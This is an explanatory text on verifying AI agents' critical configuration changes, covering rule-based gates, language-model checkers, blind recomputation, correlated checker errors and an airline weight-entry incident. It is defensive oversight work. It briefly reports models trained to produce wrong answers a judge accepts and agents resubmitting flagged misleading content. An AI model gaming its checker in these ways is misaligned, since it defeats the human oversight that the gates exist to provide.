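In the second method, a language model receives the proposed value, the field's documentation and the policy or request behind the change, and sometimes examples of right and wrong settings. It checks whether the documents support the value and outputs its reasons. Nobody has to write a rule for each setting, which saves a lot of work in systems with hundreds of them.

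Lian, Chen and colleagues described an early test in *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (2023) and later revised it to include newer models. Their system, Ciri, gives a model the configuration file or the changed lines, the name and version of the software, a few solved examples and, where available, the program code that uses the setting. It asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer. With Claude 3 Opus, Ciri correctly identified 45 of 51 real misconfigurations from open-source projects, missed five and gave one incorrect answer. The four other models in this comparison identified between 33 and 41.

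All of these models are now obsolete, so the kinds of mistakes they made are more instructive than their scores. In a larger set of artificial errors, the models were good at spotting malformed and out-of-range values, but poor at spotting errors that involved two related settings or a change between software versions. For example, they missed the error in a file that set how often to renew security tokens although the security feature was off. They also raised many false alarms. Claude 3 Opus flagged 83% of the wrong settings in this set, but only 45% of the settings it flagged were wrong. Models raised more false alarms about settings that people often discuss online.

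In one false alarm, a setting's description suggested a percentage from 0 to 100, but the software expected a fraction from 0 to 1. GPT-3.5 relied on the description and rejected the valid value 0.01. A model that reads documentation can only be as accurate about units as the documentation is. If the description of the retention field said only "how long to keep backups", a checker would have to guess the unit.

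Ciri would probably accept 30 in the retention field even with good documentation. It is prompted to say whether the configuration has any mistakes, and 30 hours doesn't conflict with the field's documentation. The checker also needs the backup policy and a question it can answer only by using the unit, such as how old the oldest surviving backup will be.

A more recent comparison seems to show that language models are far better than rules. In *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, Ghorab and Saied (2026) trained several models to recognise Kubernetes misconfigurations and applied the best one to 2,097 files held out of its training data. It reported 3,209 problems, while Kube-score, the best of six rule-based tools, reported 1,082.

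These are counts of warnings. Three of the tools together had found 1,686 distinct problems in the same collection, so the model reported roughly 1,500 more. Ghorab and Saied did not establish how many of the extra warnings were right. Some may be subtle errors that no rule covers, and some may be false alarms. On a different test set, 99.8% of the LLaMA 3 model's warnings were right, but the labels came from the same three rule-based tools, and the researchers had added artificial errors to the set. If the model agreed with the tools that closely, it is odd that it reported almost twice as many problems as they did in the other collection. Either it behaved differently on those files or the two ways of counting don't match.

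The model in the study did well on memory limits and health checks, which follow regular patterns, but missed more errors in access permissions. It was also less precise on network policies, where a setting can be valid and still unsafe. Many critical values are like this, because whether they are correct depends on what the organisation wants.

### Blind recomputation

A checker that reads a proposed value may find reasons to accept it. In blind recomputation, the checker works out the value from the evidence without seeing the proposed one, and the gate then compares the two. For the retention setting, the procedure has four steps:

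1. The gate gives the checker the current policy, the field's documentation and the original request, but not the proposal.
2. The checker returns the setting, the target system, the value and the unit, here 720 hours for the production customer database.
3. The gate converts both values to the same unit and compares them. It also compares the targets.
4. If they differ, as 30 and 720 do, the gate blocks the change and returns both values with their sources.

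The comparison must include the target as well as the value, because an agent could enter the right number, 720, on the wrong database, such as the test database. The gate should also withhold the old value, 168, from the checker where possible, since it might influence the answer too.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how much the order of work can matter. In its experiments, small language models judged answers to school mathematics problems. When the judge saw a proposed answer and was told to recompute it, it accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the proposed one, it accepted 1.2%, even though the proposed answer was still in view. Committing first therefore made the difference. For a gate, withholding the value is simpler than making sure the checker follows instructions about the order.

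There is a mathematical reason for the low rate. Suppose that the checker's answer doesn't depend on the proposal and that the gate accepts only an exact match. A wrong value can then get through only if the checker independently arrives at the same wrong value. This requires the checker to be wrong itself, so

false-approval rate ≤ 1 − *a*,

where *a* is the share of these cases that the checker solves correctly. In Zhou's experiment, the limit was about 7%. The measured 1.2% is lower because two wrong answers often differ from each other. The same reasoning shows the cost. With exact matching, the gate refuses a right value whenever the checker's own answer is wrong, so a checker that makes mistakes in 7% of those cases causes a false-rejection rate of 7%.

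The limit can also be used to test whether an existing checker recomputes values independently. The judge that saw the answer accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, although it could solve about 93% of those problems itself. It can't have been recomputing them independently, even though it was instructed to. An operator could run the same test by planting wrong values among old proposals, then measuring how often the checker accepts them and how often it gets the right value when it works alone.

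Zhou's exact figures probably don't apply to configuration values. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the experiment deliberately suppressed their reasoning when they produced the answers, so that many would be wrong. It also used school problems, which have one right answer, while a policy may allow two readings. Part of the work trained models to produce answers that the judge would accept, so not all the wrong answers were honest mistakes, but the main 4-billion-parameter judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers even before this training.

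Some systems compromise by showing the checker only part of the work. In *Solver Agent* (2026), which carries out calculations in theoretical physics, a separate model reviews each step of a derivation and receives only the claim and the earlier results it depends on. The reviewer restates the claim in its own words and, where possible, derives it by a different route or tests it on special and extreme cases. Because the reviewer sees the claim, Zhou's limit doesn't protect it, and *Solver Agent* acknowledges that review can overlook a defect. Testing extreme cases would still be useful for settings. For example, a checker could ask which backups will exist 31 hours after the change, which would make the wrong unit obvious.

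### Choosing a tolerance

For a retention period, the two values should match exactly when expressed in the same unit. Other values come from measurements or forecasts, so two careful agents will get slightly different results. The gate then needs a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept.

Suppose an agent must also set the storage limit for the backups. Thirty days at six backups a day makes 180 backups, and at about 5 gigabytes each they need 900 gigabytes. One agent may measure last week's backups and another last month's. If the checker's estimate can be wrong by up to *e*, the tolerance *t* must be at least *e*, or the gate will sometimes refuse a right value. If a deviation of *d* or more does harm, the tolerance must also be smaller than *d* − *e*, because the checker's estimate may be wrong in the same direction as the proposal. Together these conditions give

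*e* ≤ *t* < *d* − *e*,

which is possible only if *d* is more than twice *e*. If the estimate is good to within 40 gigabytes and a limit that is 150 too low would stop the backups, any tolerance from 40 up to just under 110 works. If the estimate is good only to within 80, no tolerance can both accept every right value and refuse every harmful one. The checker then needs better measurements, or the gate has to defer to a person.

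Someone should set the tolerance before the comparison, because it is easy to call a difference small after seeing it. The tolerance can also be wider on one side. For a storage limit, it can be wider on the high side, because a limit that is too high wastes some money, while one that is too low stops the backups.

A tolerance weakens the protection of exact matching, because a wrong value can pass if the checker arrives at one close to it. Blind recomputation also works badly when many values are acceptable. One engineer may set a network timeout to 20 seconds and another to 30, both with good reasons, so a disagreement between two agents would be little evidence of an error. For such settings, defining an acceptable range and observing how the system performs is usually better. Recomputation from an outdated policy also gives an outdated answer, however independently the checker works.

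### Trial runs and rehearsals

The fourth method is to apply the value and see what happens, either on a copy of the system, on a small part of the live system or, with more risk, on the whole live system. This requires a suitable environment, a way to measure the effect and a statement of the expected result. It can reveal problems that no document mentions, such as a missing file or an address the system can't reach.

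Lian and colleagues compared Ciri with Ctest, a tool that runs a program's existing tests with the proposed settings. Ctest detected 41 of the same 51 misconfigurations. It took 20 to 230 minutes per file, while Ciri with Claude 3 Opus took about a minute or less. Ctest can detect problems in the environment, which accounted for three of the six cases Ciri got wrong. But in some tests, the software silently replaced a bad value with its default and continued, so the test passed. A trial run should therefore check which value the software is using, as well as whether it has crashed.

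A rehearsal for the retention setting could simply apply the new value to a list of existing backups and show which ones would be deleted. With retention set to 168 hours and a backup every four hours, the system holds 42 backups. Changing the value to 30 would delete about 34 of them. Extending retention from 7 days to 30 days should delete none, so the result looks wrong even to someone who has forgotten that the field is in hours. The correct value, 720, would delete none, and the number of backups would start to grow.

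Waiting for a fault to appear would be much less useful. On a new database, retention periods of 30 hours and 720 hours have the same effect for more than a day, because no backup is old enough to delete. The checker has to calculate the later effect or move the copy's clock forward. A copy can also differ from the live system in a way that matters, as in Atlassian's deletion of customer sites, where the test environment didn't contain the identifiers involved.

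The checker usually observes the live system after the change, so observation can limit the damage but not prevent it. The operators can reduce the risk by applying the value to one unimportant database first, or by delaying any deletion for a few days. Continued observation is useful because a setting that was right when the gate committed it may change later without passing through the gate again.

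### When the observation itself may be wrong

Configuration drift is the difference between a system's written specification and its actual state. It can arise when an engineer makes an emergency repair by hand, or when an update changes a setting. An agent can look for drift with tools that read logs, measurements and settings, but those tools may be faulty. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that checks whether a server is reachable by sending a signal to the address on its list. If someone has since given that address to another machine, the tool contacts the wrong machine and reports that the server is healthy.

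RIVA deals with this by requiring more than one way of checking each property. A verifier agent reads the specification and chooses a property to check. A second agent reviews the checks already run on that property, designs a different one, runs it and records the command, the result and a short interpretation. The verifier may reach a conclusion only when the record contains *K* different checks. If *K* is 2, for example, the agents might test a server both by sending it a signal and by sending it a message.

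Abuzakuk and colleagues tested this on AIOpsLab, a collection of simulated cloud systems with planted faults. The agents had to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause. The researchers imitated a faulty tool by making either the log reader or the measurement reader return an empty answer without an error message. They ran each task five times and compared RIVA with a single agent with the same kinds of tools.

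| System | Success with working tools | Success with faulty log reader | Success with faulty measurement reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two different checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three different checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two checks raised the success rate from 27.3% to 50.0%, averaged over the two kinds of fault. With three checks, RIVA never finished a task, because the simulated systems didn't have three different ways to check the same property and the agents kept searching until they ran out of steps. A gate that requires several observations therefore needs a rule for when there aren't enough, such as deferring to a person.

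The table doesn't fully support the explanation that RIVA succeeds by detecting faulty tools. The single agent did about as well with a faulty tool as with working ones, so the faulty tool did little harm that RIVA could have prevented. RIVA with two checks even did better with faulty tools than with working ones, which suggests that the results vary considerably by chance or that the logs were sometimes a distraction. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to dividing the work between two agents. But RIVA with one check also divides the work, and it did no better than the single agent, so requiring a second, different check seems to have mattered even when all the tools worked. Half of the tasks still failed, and they involved diagnosing faults, which is harder than confirming one known setting.

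For the retention period, one check could read the setting through the database's management interface, and another could look up the date of the oldest backup in storage. If the interface reports 720 hours but no backup is older than 30 hours, something is wrong with the setting, the tool or the deletion process. The gate can stop and call a person without identifying which one is at fault.

### Which errors each method catches

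The next table shows the results of applying the methods to the five errors from the first section, assuming that the current value is 168 hours, that the rules cover only type, range and the backup interval, and that the gate has supplied the current policy.

| Entry in the field | Fixed rules | Model reading the documents | Blind recomputation | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, meaning days | Accept it | Catches it if the documentation gives the unit and the model uses it | Catches it unless the checker also assumes days | Shows about 34 deletions |
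| 168, from an old policy | Accept it | Catches it | Catches it | Shows no change, although the policy requires one |
| 720 on the test database | Accept it | Catches it if the request names the database | Catches it if the gate compares targets | Shows no change in production |
| 72 instead of 720 | Accept it | Usually catches it | Catches it | Shows 24 deletions |
| Blank, so a default of 8 applies | Accept it | Catches it if the documentation gives the default | Catches it, because there is no value to match 720 | Shows 40 deletions if it includes the default |

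Fixed rules do badly here because these errors were chosen to get past them, but they take almost no computation, so it makes sense to run them first. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which classifies checks on language models by what the verdict rests on, gives similar advice. If a program can test a property, the check should rest on that test. If not, a model's verdict is only a probe for errors, and people should label and use it as one. The paper also warns that a checker can't detect its own blind spots and that taking more samples doesn't remove them.

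When a critical value has one right answer, the checker should next recompute it without seeing the original, and fall back on reading documents where several answers are acceptable. Rehearsing a change is worth the extra time when the change can delete something or is hard to undo.

### Rules and a model checker together

A study from the Charité hospital in Berlin measured the effect of adding a model checker to rules. It tested entries in medical records rather than machine settings, but the problem is similar. A record system will accept an entry with the wrong side of the body, just as a database will accept the wrong number of hours, and other people then rely on it.

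In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) wrote 48 fictional cases in which an agent had to record how a finding was communicated, prepare notes for a meeting of cancer specialists or update a follow-up recommendation. For 43 of the cases, they also wrote a version with a misleading statement in one document, such as a transfer letter that named the wrong side. Six agents worked through all 91 versions under three conditions, for a total of 1,638 runs. An ordinary program compared the agents' entries with a standard that three radiologists had agreed on.

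In one condition, the software checked only permissions and basic validity. In another, it also applied eleven rules, which tested, for example, whether a cited report existed, was current and belonged to the right examination. In the last, a language model, Gemma-4-31B, reviewed every entry that passed the rules. The model saw the proposed entry and all the documents available to the agent, so it checked the entry against the documents rather than working out the value without seeing the entry.

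| Condition | Runs with a high-severity error | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | no blocks |
| With rules | 16.7% | 36% of 196 |
| With rules and a model checker | 13.2% | 32% of 595 |

The two layers together removed about a third of the serious errors. The model checker accounted for 3.5 percentage points of the reduction (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.3). The rules alone accounted for an estimated 2.8 points, but the interval included zero. These are averages over all six agents from an exploratory analysis. For any single agent, the effect was too small to measure reliably.

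Most entries passed without a block, but about two in three of the blocks that did occur were unnecessary. They didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, because the agents could revise each blocked entry twice. If a person had had to handle the blocks instead, most of the interruptions would have been pointless. In the condition with rules alone, half of the unnecessary blocks came from a single rule that rejected any status claim for which nobody had defined a test. A cautious default like this needs a fairly complete set of tests.

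In 24% of the runs with at least one justified block, the final record still contained a serious error. Some agents removed only the statement that the gate had flagged and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content. A gate for configuration values should therefore check the whole proposal after every revision, including the parts it accepted before.

Many of the remaining errors are due to the misleading documents. With both layers in place, 17.4% of the runs with such a document still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually read the document, and more than half of their wrong statements in these runs cited it as the source. A rule can confirm that a cited letter exists and belongs to the right patient, but not that the side given in the letter is correct.

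Eminovic and colleagues also tried a stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two of the agents. It blocked about half as many entries as Gemma had, but only 28% of its blocks were justified. The rate of serious errors did not fall. It was an estimated 2.1 points higher, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The researchers' explanation is that the remaining errors seemed well supported by the documents. In the retention example, an undated old copy of the policy would have the same effect. A stronger model would read "7 days" correctly and approve 168, and only a current copy or a question to the policy's owner would reveal the mistake.

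## How much a second or third check adds

When a checker misses wrong values, the gate's operators can add another checker or run the same one several times. The benefit depends on how often each check errs and how often the checks miss the same wrong values. If they always miss the same ones, a second check catches nothing new.

### One check on 10,000 proposals

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 critical values a year, and 2% of them are wrong. A checker approves 10% of the wrong values and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

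| | Approved | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong values | 20 | 180 |
| 9,800 right values | 9,310 | 490 |

The share of wrong values among those that take effect falls from 2% to 0.21%. But the checker blocks 670 values, and only 180 of them, or 27%, are wrong. Right values outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a low false-rejection rate causes many needless blocks. If the proposer got only 0.2% of its values wrong, the same checker would block 18 wrong values and 499 right ones, so only 3.5% of its blocks would be justified.

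Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, expresses the benefit of a check as a change in the odds that a value is right. Before the check, the odds are 9,800 to 200, or 49 to 1. The check multiplies them by the rate at which it accepts right values divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones, here 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. The odds for an accepted value are then 465.5 to 1, or 9,310 to 20. If further checks were independent, each would multiply the odds by 9.5 again, and after three checks about one accepted value in 42,000 would be wrong.

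Measured rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones both vary widely between checkers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of automatic checkers used to train language models. On a set of mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At these rates, the first model would let through 67 wrong values among the 10,000 proposals and block 1,588 right ones, while the second would let through 4 and block 3,842. Checking configuration values may be easier or harder than checking mathematics.

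### The proposer's own errors

The false-approval rate in such a calculation has to reflect the kinds of errors this proposer makes. AceMath's 2.0% may be too low, because the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions of right ones.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly approved 32% of the incorrect answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to make visible errors, such as contradicting themselves. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, as an agent would if it assumed the retention field was in days and then correctly explained that the policy requires 30 days.

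A better proposer may therefore reduce the number of wrong values in the live system by less than expected, or even increase it. If it makes half as many mistakes but the checker accepts three times as large a share of them, 30 wrong values get through instead of 20. Zhou and colleagues compared two sizes of the model Gemma 2 on fairly easy problems, with GPT-4o as the checker. The larger model's lead shrank from 10.3 percentage points before checking to 2.5 afterwards.

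The benefit of a check also depends on how the two agents are related. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and measured the benefit as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right before checking. In the example above, this is 99.79% − 98% = 1.79 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, and models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family.

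In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) found that models failed to correct, on average, 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could catch when someone else presented them. This supports using a separate checker, even one that uses the same model, because the checker receives the proposer's value as outside input. The result doesn't show how many errors the model misses in both situations, which are the ones that would get past the gate.

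### Two checks that must both approve

Suppose the gate commits a value only if two checkers approve it, so a wrong value gets through only if both miss it. Let *a* be each checker's false-approval rate and *r* the correlation between their misses. *r* is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same values.

Score each checker 1 when it misses a wrong value and 0 when it catches it. Each score has an average of *a* and a variance of *a*(1 − *a*), and the covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − *a*². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so

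*r* = (P(both miss) − *a*²) / (*a*(1 − *a*)),

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = *a*² + *r* · *a*(1 − *a*).

If *a* = 0.10 and the checkers' errors are independent, 1% of wrong values get past both checkers, or 2 of the 200 on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037, or 7.4 of the 200 on average. The second checker still misses 10% of all wrong values, but it misses 37% of those the first one missed.

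Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for checkers with different false-approval rates, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

P(both miss) = *a*₁*a*₂ + *r* · √(*a*₁(1 − *a*₁)) · √(*a*₂(1 − *a*₂)).

Without knowing the correlation, an operator can still limit the range of possible results. The Fréchet bounds, which hold for any two events, are

max(0, *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*a*₁, *a*₂).

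In the example, between 0 and 20 wrong values could get through. One checker alone lets 20 through, and a second veto cannot increase that number. Gorbett and colleagues describe two checkers that miss 10% and 5% of errors. Together they miss 0.5% if they are independent and 5% at worst, even though each checker's accuracy is the same in both cases.

A second checker that differs more from the first may also be less accurate, as Gorbett and colleagues point out, so the one whose errors correlate least with the first checker's may not be the best choice. If the second checker in the example had a correlation of only 0.1 but missed 25% of wrong values, the joint miss rate would be about 3.8%, and 7.6 wrong values would get through instead of 7.4.

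### Three or more checks

A common summary for larger groups is the effective number of checks,

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the actual number and *r* the average correlation between pairs. It comes from the variance of an average. If *k* equally correlated verdicts are averaged, the result varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent verdicts. With a correlation of 0.3, two checks count as 1.5, five as 2.3 and ten as 2.7. However many checks the operator adds, the effective number stays below 1/*r*, here 3.3.

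Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) applied this formula to nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A gate that requires every checker to approve also relies on unanimous agreement.

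The effective number of checks is useful as a warning, but it applies to votes and averages and doesn't give the rate at which all the checks miss the same error. For two checks that each miss 10% of errors, with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 1.54. Raising 0.10 to that power gives a joint miss rate of 2.9%, but the true rate is 3.7%.

With three or more checks, knowing exactly how often each pair misses the same error isn't enough to work out how often all of them miss it. Li (2026) proves this in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* with three events that each happen half the time and coincide in pairs 27% of the time. All three can coincide either 4% or 27% of the time without changing those pairwise rates. By the same reasoning, a third checker in the example, with the same error rate and the same correlation with each of the others,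 might catch all of the 7.4 remaining wrong values or none.

### Why later checks catch less

To predict the effect of more checks, an operator needs some assumption about why the misses coincide. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, assumes that some wrong values are harder to catch than others. The model works as follows for a gate that requires every check to approve:

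1. Each wrong value has its own probability *q* of getting past a single check.
2. For that value, the checks are independent, so it gets past all *k* of them with probability *q*ᵏ.
3. The average of *q*ᵏ over the proposer's wrong values is the share of wrong values that the gate accepts.

Suppose the agent makes 100 errors in retention settings. Half are slipped digits, which a check misses 10% of the time, and half are wrong units, which it misses 50% of the time. The average false-approval rate is 30%. After the first check, 5 slipped digits and 25 wrong units remain. Because most of the remaining errors are wrong units, which are harder to catch, the second check misses 43% of them and leaves 13. Independent checks with a constant false-approval rate of 30% would leave 9. After a third check, 6.3 errors remain on average, compared with 2.7 at the constant rate.

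Han replaces the two kinds of error with a continuous range, using a beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with parameters *A* and *B*. The average false-approval rate is *A*/(*A* + *B*), and the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong value is 1/(*A* + *B* + 1). Check number *k* misses a share (*A* + *k* − 1)/(*A* + *B* + *k* − 1) of the errors that reach it. This share rises towards 1 as *k* grows.

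In the main numerical example, half of the proposed answers are right, right answers always pass, the average false-approval rate is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.3. This gives *A* = 0.7 and *B* ≈ 1.63.

| Number of checks | Wrong among accepted, if independent | Wrong among accepted, in Han's model | Share of remaining errors that the last check misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30% |
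| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 51% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 74% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | 86% |

The first row is the same under both assumptions, so measuring how well one check works doesn't reveal the difference between them. By five checks, assuming independence underestimates the share of wrong answers that get through by a factor of twenty. When there are already many checks, doubling their number cuts that share to about a third in Han's example, whereas under independence it would square the share, which would quickly approach zero.

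These figures come from a mathematical model, and Han tested the method only on simulated data. The model uses the beta distribution for convenience. An agent that sets configuration values should also be right far more than half the time. The assumption that the checks are interchangeable fits repeated runs of one checker, which differ because language models choose their words partly at random. It fits a pair of different models less well, and hardly fits a model paired with a rehearsal or a database lookup. But the basic effect doesn't depend on the beta distribution, because early checks tend to catch the easier errors whenever some errors are harder to catch than others.

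### Errors that no checker catches

Some errors may get past every check. If the only available policy summary omits the unit, rereading it won't reveal the unit. Suppose a share *c* of wrong values is undetectable in this way. In Han's model, if right values always pass, no number of checks can improve the odds that an accepted value is right by more than a factor of 1/*c*. If half the values are right at first and 10% of the errors are undetectable, at least 9.1% of the accepted values will be wrong.

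Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, describes a simpler kind of dependence. With probability *s*, a case defeats every model at once. Otherwise the models err independently at a rate *e*. The probability that all *k* err is then

*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*ᵏ,

which never falls below *s*. Setting *s* to about 3.2% and *e* to 7% reproduces the false-approval rate of 10% and the correlation of 0.3 from the example of 10,000 proposals. The table shows how many of the 200 wrong values would get through under each assumption.

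| Number of checks | Independent | Han's model | Chen's common shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.4 | 6.5 |

The last two columns match for one and two checks but differ after that. An operator who knew only the error rate and the correlation couldn't tell which column applied, and therefore whether a third check would be worth having.

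Real models seem to fail together more often than their correlations suggest. Chen had 67 models solve mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about 2.5 times the rate that a standard correlation-based calculation predicted. That figure is based on only 17 problems, and the models were solving problems rather than checking answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

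### When extra checks do harm

Each additional check also refuses some right values. Correlation between checkers reduces this number, because a right value is blocked if either checker refuses it, and correlated checkers often refuse the same ones. Li illustrates both the harm and the benefit of correlation with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and have a correlation of 0.298. They fail together 6.7 times as often as independent steps would, but at least one fails in 8.3% of cases instead of 9.75%. In the example, where the false-rejection rate is also 5%, two independent checks would block 956 right values, and two checks with a correlation of 0.3 would block about 816.

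Even so, the price of catching another error rises quickly. If the correlation is 0.3 for both kinds of mistake and both follow Han's model, the costs are:

| Check | Further wrong values caught | Further right values blocked | Right values blocked per wrong value caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 490 | 2.7 |
| Second | 12.6 | 326 | 26 |
| Third | 3.6 | 242 | 67 |

On these figures, a third check makes sense only if a wrong value does more harm than 67 needless blocks. That may be true when the wrong value could destroy a customer database. But a needless block can do damage too. If the gate refuses the correct 720 while the field still contains 168, the system goes on deleting about six backups a day that the policy requires it to keep, until someone resolves the dispute.

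In extreme cases, further checks can make the accepted values less reliable. Han gives an example in which half the answers are right, and a check accepts on average 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 31% after one check to 21% after five, then rises to 38% after twenty. This happens because a few wrong answers are almost certain to pass each check, while hardly any right ones are, so later checks remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

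A gate with such a checker would become unusable before it reached that point, since five checks would reject about 82% of right answers. Still, the example shows that a check can be better than guessing on average and do harm when repeated. With the 5% false-rejection rate in the table above, the accepted values would keep getting more reliable, because most right values pass every time, and the drawback would be the right values that get blocked.

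### Estimating the correlation

An operator can estimate the correlation from errors whose right answers are already known. Han proposes running the same checker at least twice on each of the proposer's own errors. Let *m*₁ be the share of all verdicts that are approvals and *m*₂ the share of errors that the checker approves both times. The estimate is

*r* = (*m*₂ − *m*₁²) / (*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)).

Suppose the checker reviews each of 200 known errors twice, and approves 8 of them both times and 24 of them once. Then *m*₁ = 40/400 = 0.10, *m*₂ = 8/200 = 0.04, and *r* = 0.03/0.09 = 0.33. Counts this small give only a rough estimate of *r*. If the checker had approved 5 errors twice and 30 once, *m*₁ would be the same but *r* would be 0.17.

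Li calculates that if checkers jointly miss 3.7% of errors, an audit needs about 80 known errors to have a 95% chance of finding at least one joint miss. At 1%, the rate for independent checkers in the example, it needs about 300. Estimating the joint miss rate precisely takes many more.

The choice of errors used to test a checker matters as much as their number. If the operator only knows about errors that the checker caught, the checker will look better than it is, so someone also has to audit a sample of the values it approved. Planted errors should copy mistakes the proposer has made, since a checker that catches every randomly changed digit may still accept a realistic error such as 30 hours.

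Two verdicts per error are enough to estimate the correlation, but not to predict the effect of many checks. In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) similarly concludes that two answers per known case put bounds on what further majority votes can add, but don't determine exactly how accuracy changes with the number of votes.

The limit on what repeated checks can catch is the hardest part to measure. Han simulated two checkers, with 10% of the errors being hard to catch. The first checker never caught these hard errors, and the second caught them 3% of the time. The results looked almost the same after five verdicts per error, and it took 50 verdicts per error to tell the checkers apart. Yet if half the answers were right at first, unlimited checks by the first checker would leave 9.1% of accepted answers wrong, while unlimited checks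 by the second would leave none wrong.

An estimate from repeated runs applies only to the checker that was run. An operator can find out what a different second checker would add by running both on the same known errors and counting how many both approve. The share that both approve is their joint miss rate, and measuring it this way requires no assumption about correlation. If it is close to the miss rate of one checker alone, Han recommends changing the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks of the same kind.

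## When proposer and checker rely on the same input

A checker can be a different model from the proposer, run in a separate process, and still approve a wrong value because one false statement has reached both agents. Suppose an engineer at the company once wrote a note for colleagues that gives the unit of the retention field as days, although the field counts hours. The note can get the value 30 past a checker by three routes:

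- Both agents read the note. The proposer enters 30, and the checker, working without sight of the proposal, also arrives at 30. The gate finds a match and commits the value.
- The agents read different pages with one origin. Someone has copied the note's sentence into the help text of the company's administration tool. The proposer reads the note, the checker reads the help text, and the two seem to confirm each other.
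- The checker inherits the proposer's reading. It has the manufacturer's documentation, which gives the unit as hours, but it also receives the proposer's comment that 30 is right because the field counts days. It could find the error, but it may follow the comment instead.

Blind recomputation protects against an inherited reading but, as with an outdated policy, not against a wrong document.

### A wrong weight at Melbourne Airport

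Pilots cross-checked critical values long before AI agents did. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011) describes an error made on 20 March 2009, while the crew of Emirates Flight 407, an Airbus A340 with 275 people on board, prepared to fly from Melbourne to Dubai. The aircraft's flight computer showed a take-off weight of 361.9 tonnes. The first officer meant to add a tonne for late changes and enter 362.9 into a laptop that calculates take-off speeds and engine thrust, but typed 262.9. The laptop returned figures for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter, and the first officer copied them, along with the weight, onto the flight plan.

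The airline's procedures contained five checks that should have exposed the wrong weight.

| Check | What the crew had to compare | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain's silent review of the laptop entries | Laptop weight and flight computer weight | The captain began it but was probably distracted |
| Spoken comparison | Laptop weight and flight computer weight | The crew left it out |
| Silent comparison after the load sheet arrived | Flight plan weight and flight computer weight | The crew either left it out or missed the difference |
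| Reading both weights aloud | Flight plan weight and flight computer weight | The first officer read the written 262.9 as 326.9, then as 362.9 |
| Comparison of a speed that depends mainly on weight | 225 knots from the laptop and 265 from the flight computer | The captain accepted 265, although the limit was a difference of two knots |

All five led back to a weight that had not come from the laptop, so the crew had independent evidence and failed to use it. In that respect the accident is a poor example of a shared source. But the crew also compared two sets of figures that had both been copied from the laptop. The captain typed the speeds and thrust setting into the flight computer and read them aloud, while the first officer compared them with the flight plan. They matched because they had the same source. A French study that the ATSB cites found the same weakness in other airlines'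 procedures, which checked that a pilot had entered a value correctly but not that the value was accurate.

While reading the weights aloud, the first officer changed the written 2 to a 3, thinking it was a copying mistake. This change removed the discrepancy from the flight plan but left the error in the laptop's calculation.

Even with an attentive crew, the speed comparison would have been weakened by an instruction that let the captain take the speed from a printed handbook instead of the laptop. With the correct weight, the handbook would have given the same speed as the flight computer, so the captain would have compared two correct figures without looking at the wrong one. An independent source is useful only if someone compares it with the value that will take effect.

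The aircraft struck its tail on the runway and ran past the end before it climbed away. It returned safely, with no reported injuries. The crew noticed the wrong weight only while preparing to land, according to the ATSB's *Preliminary report* (2009).

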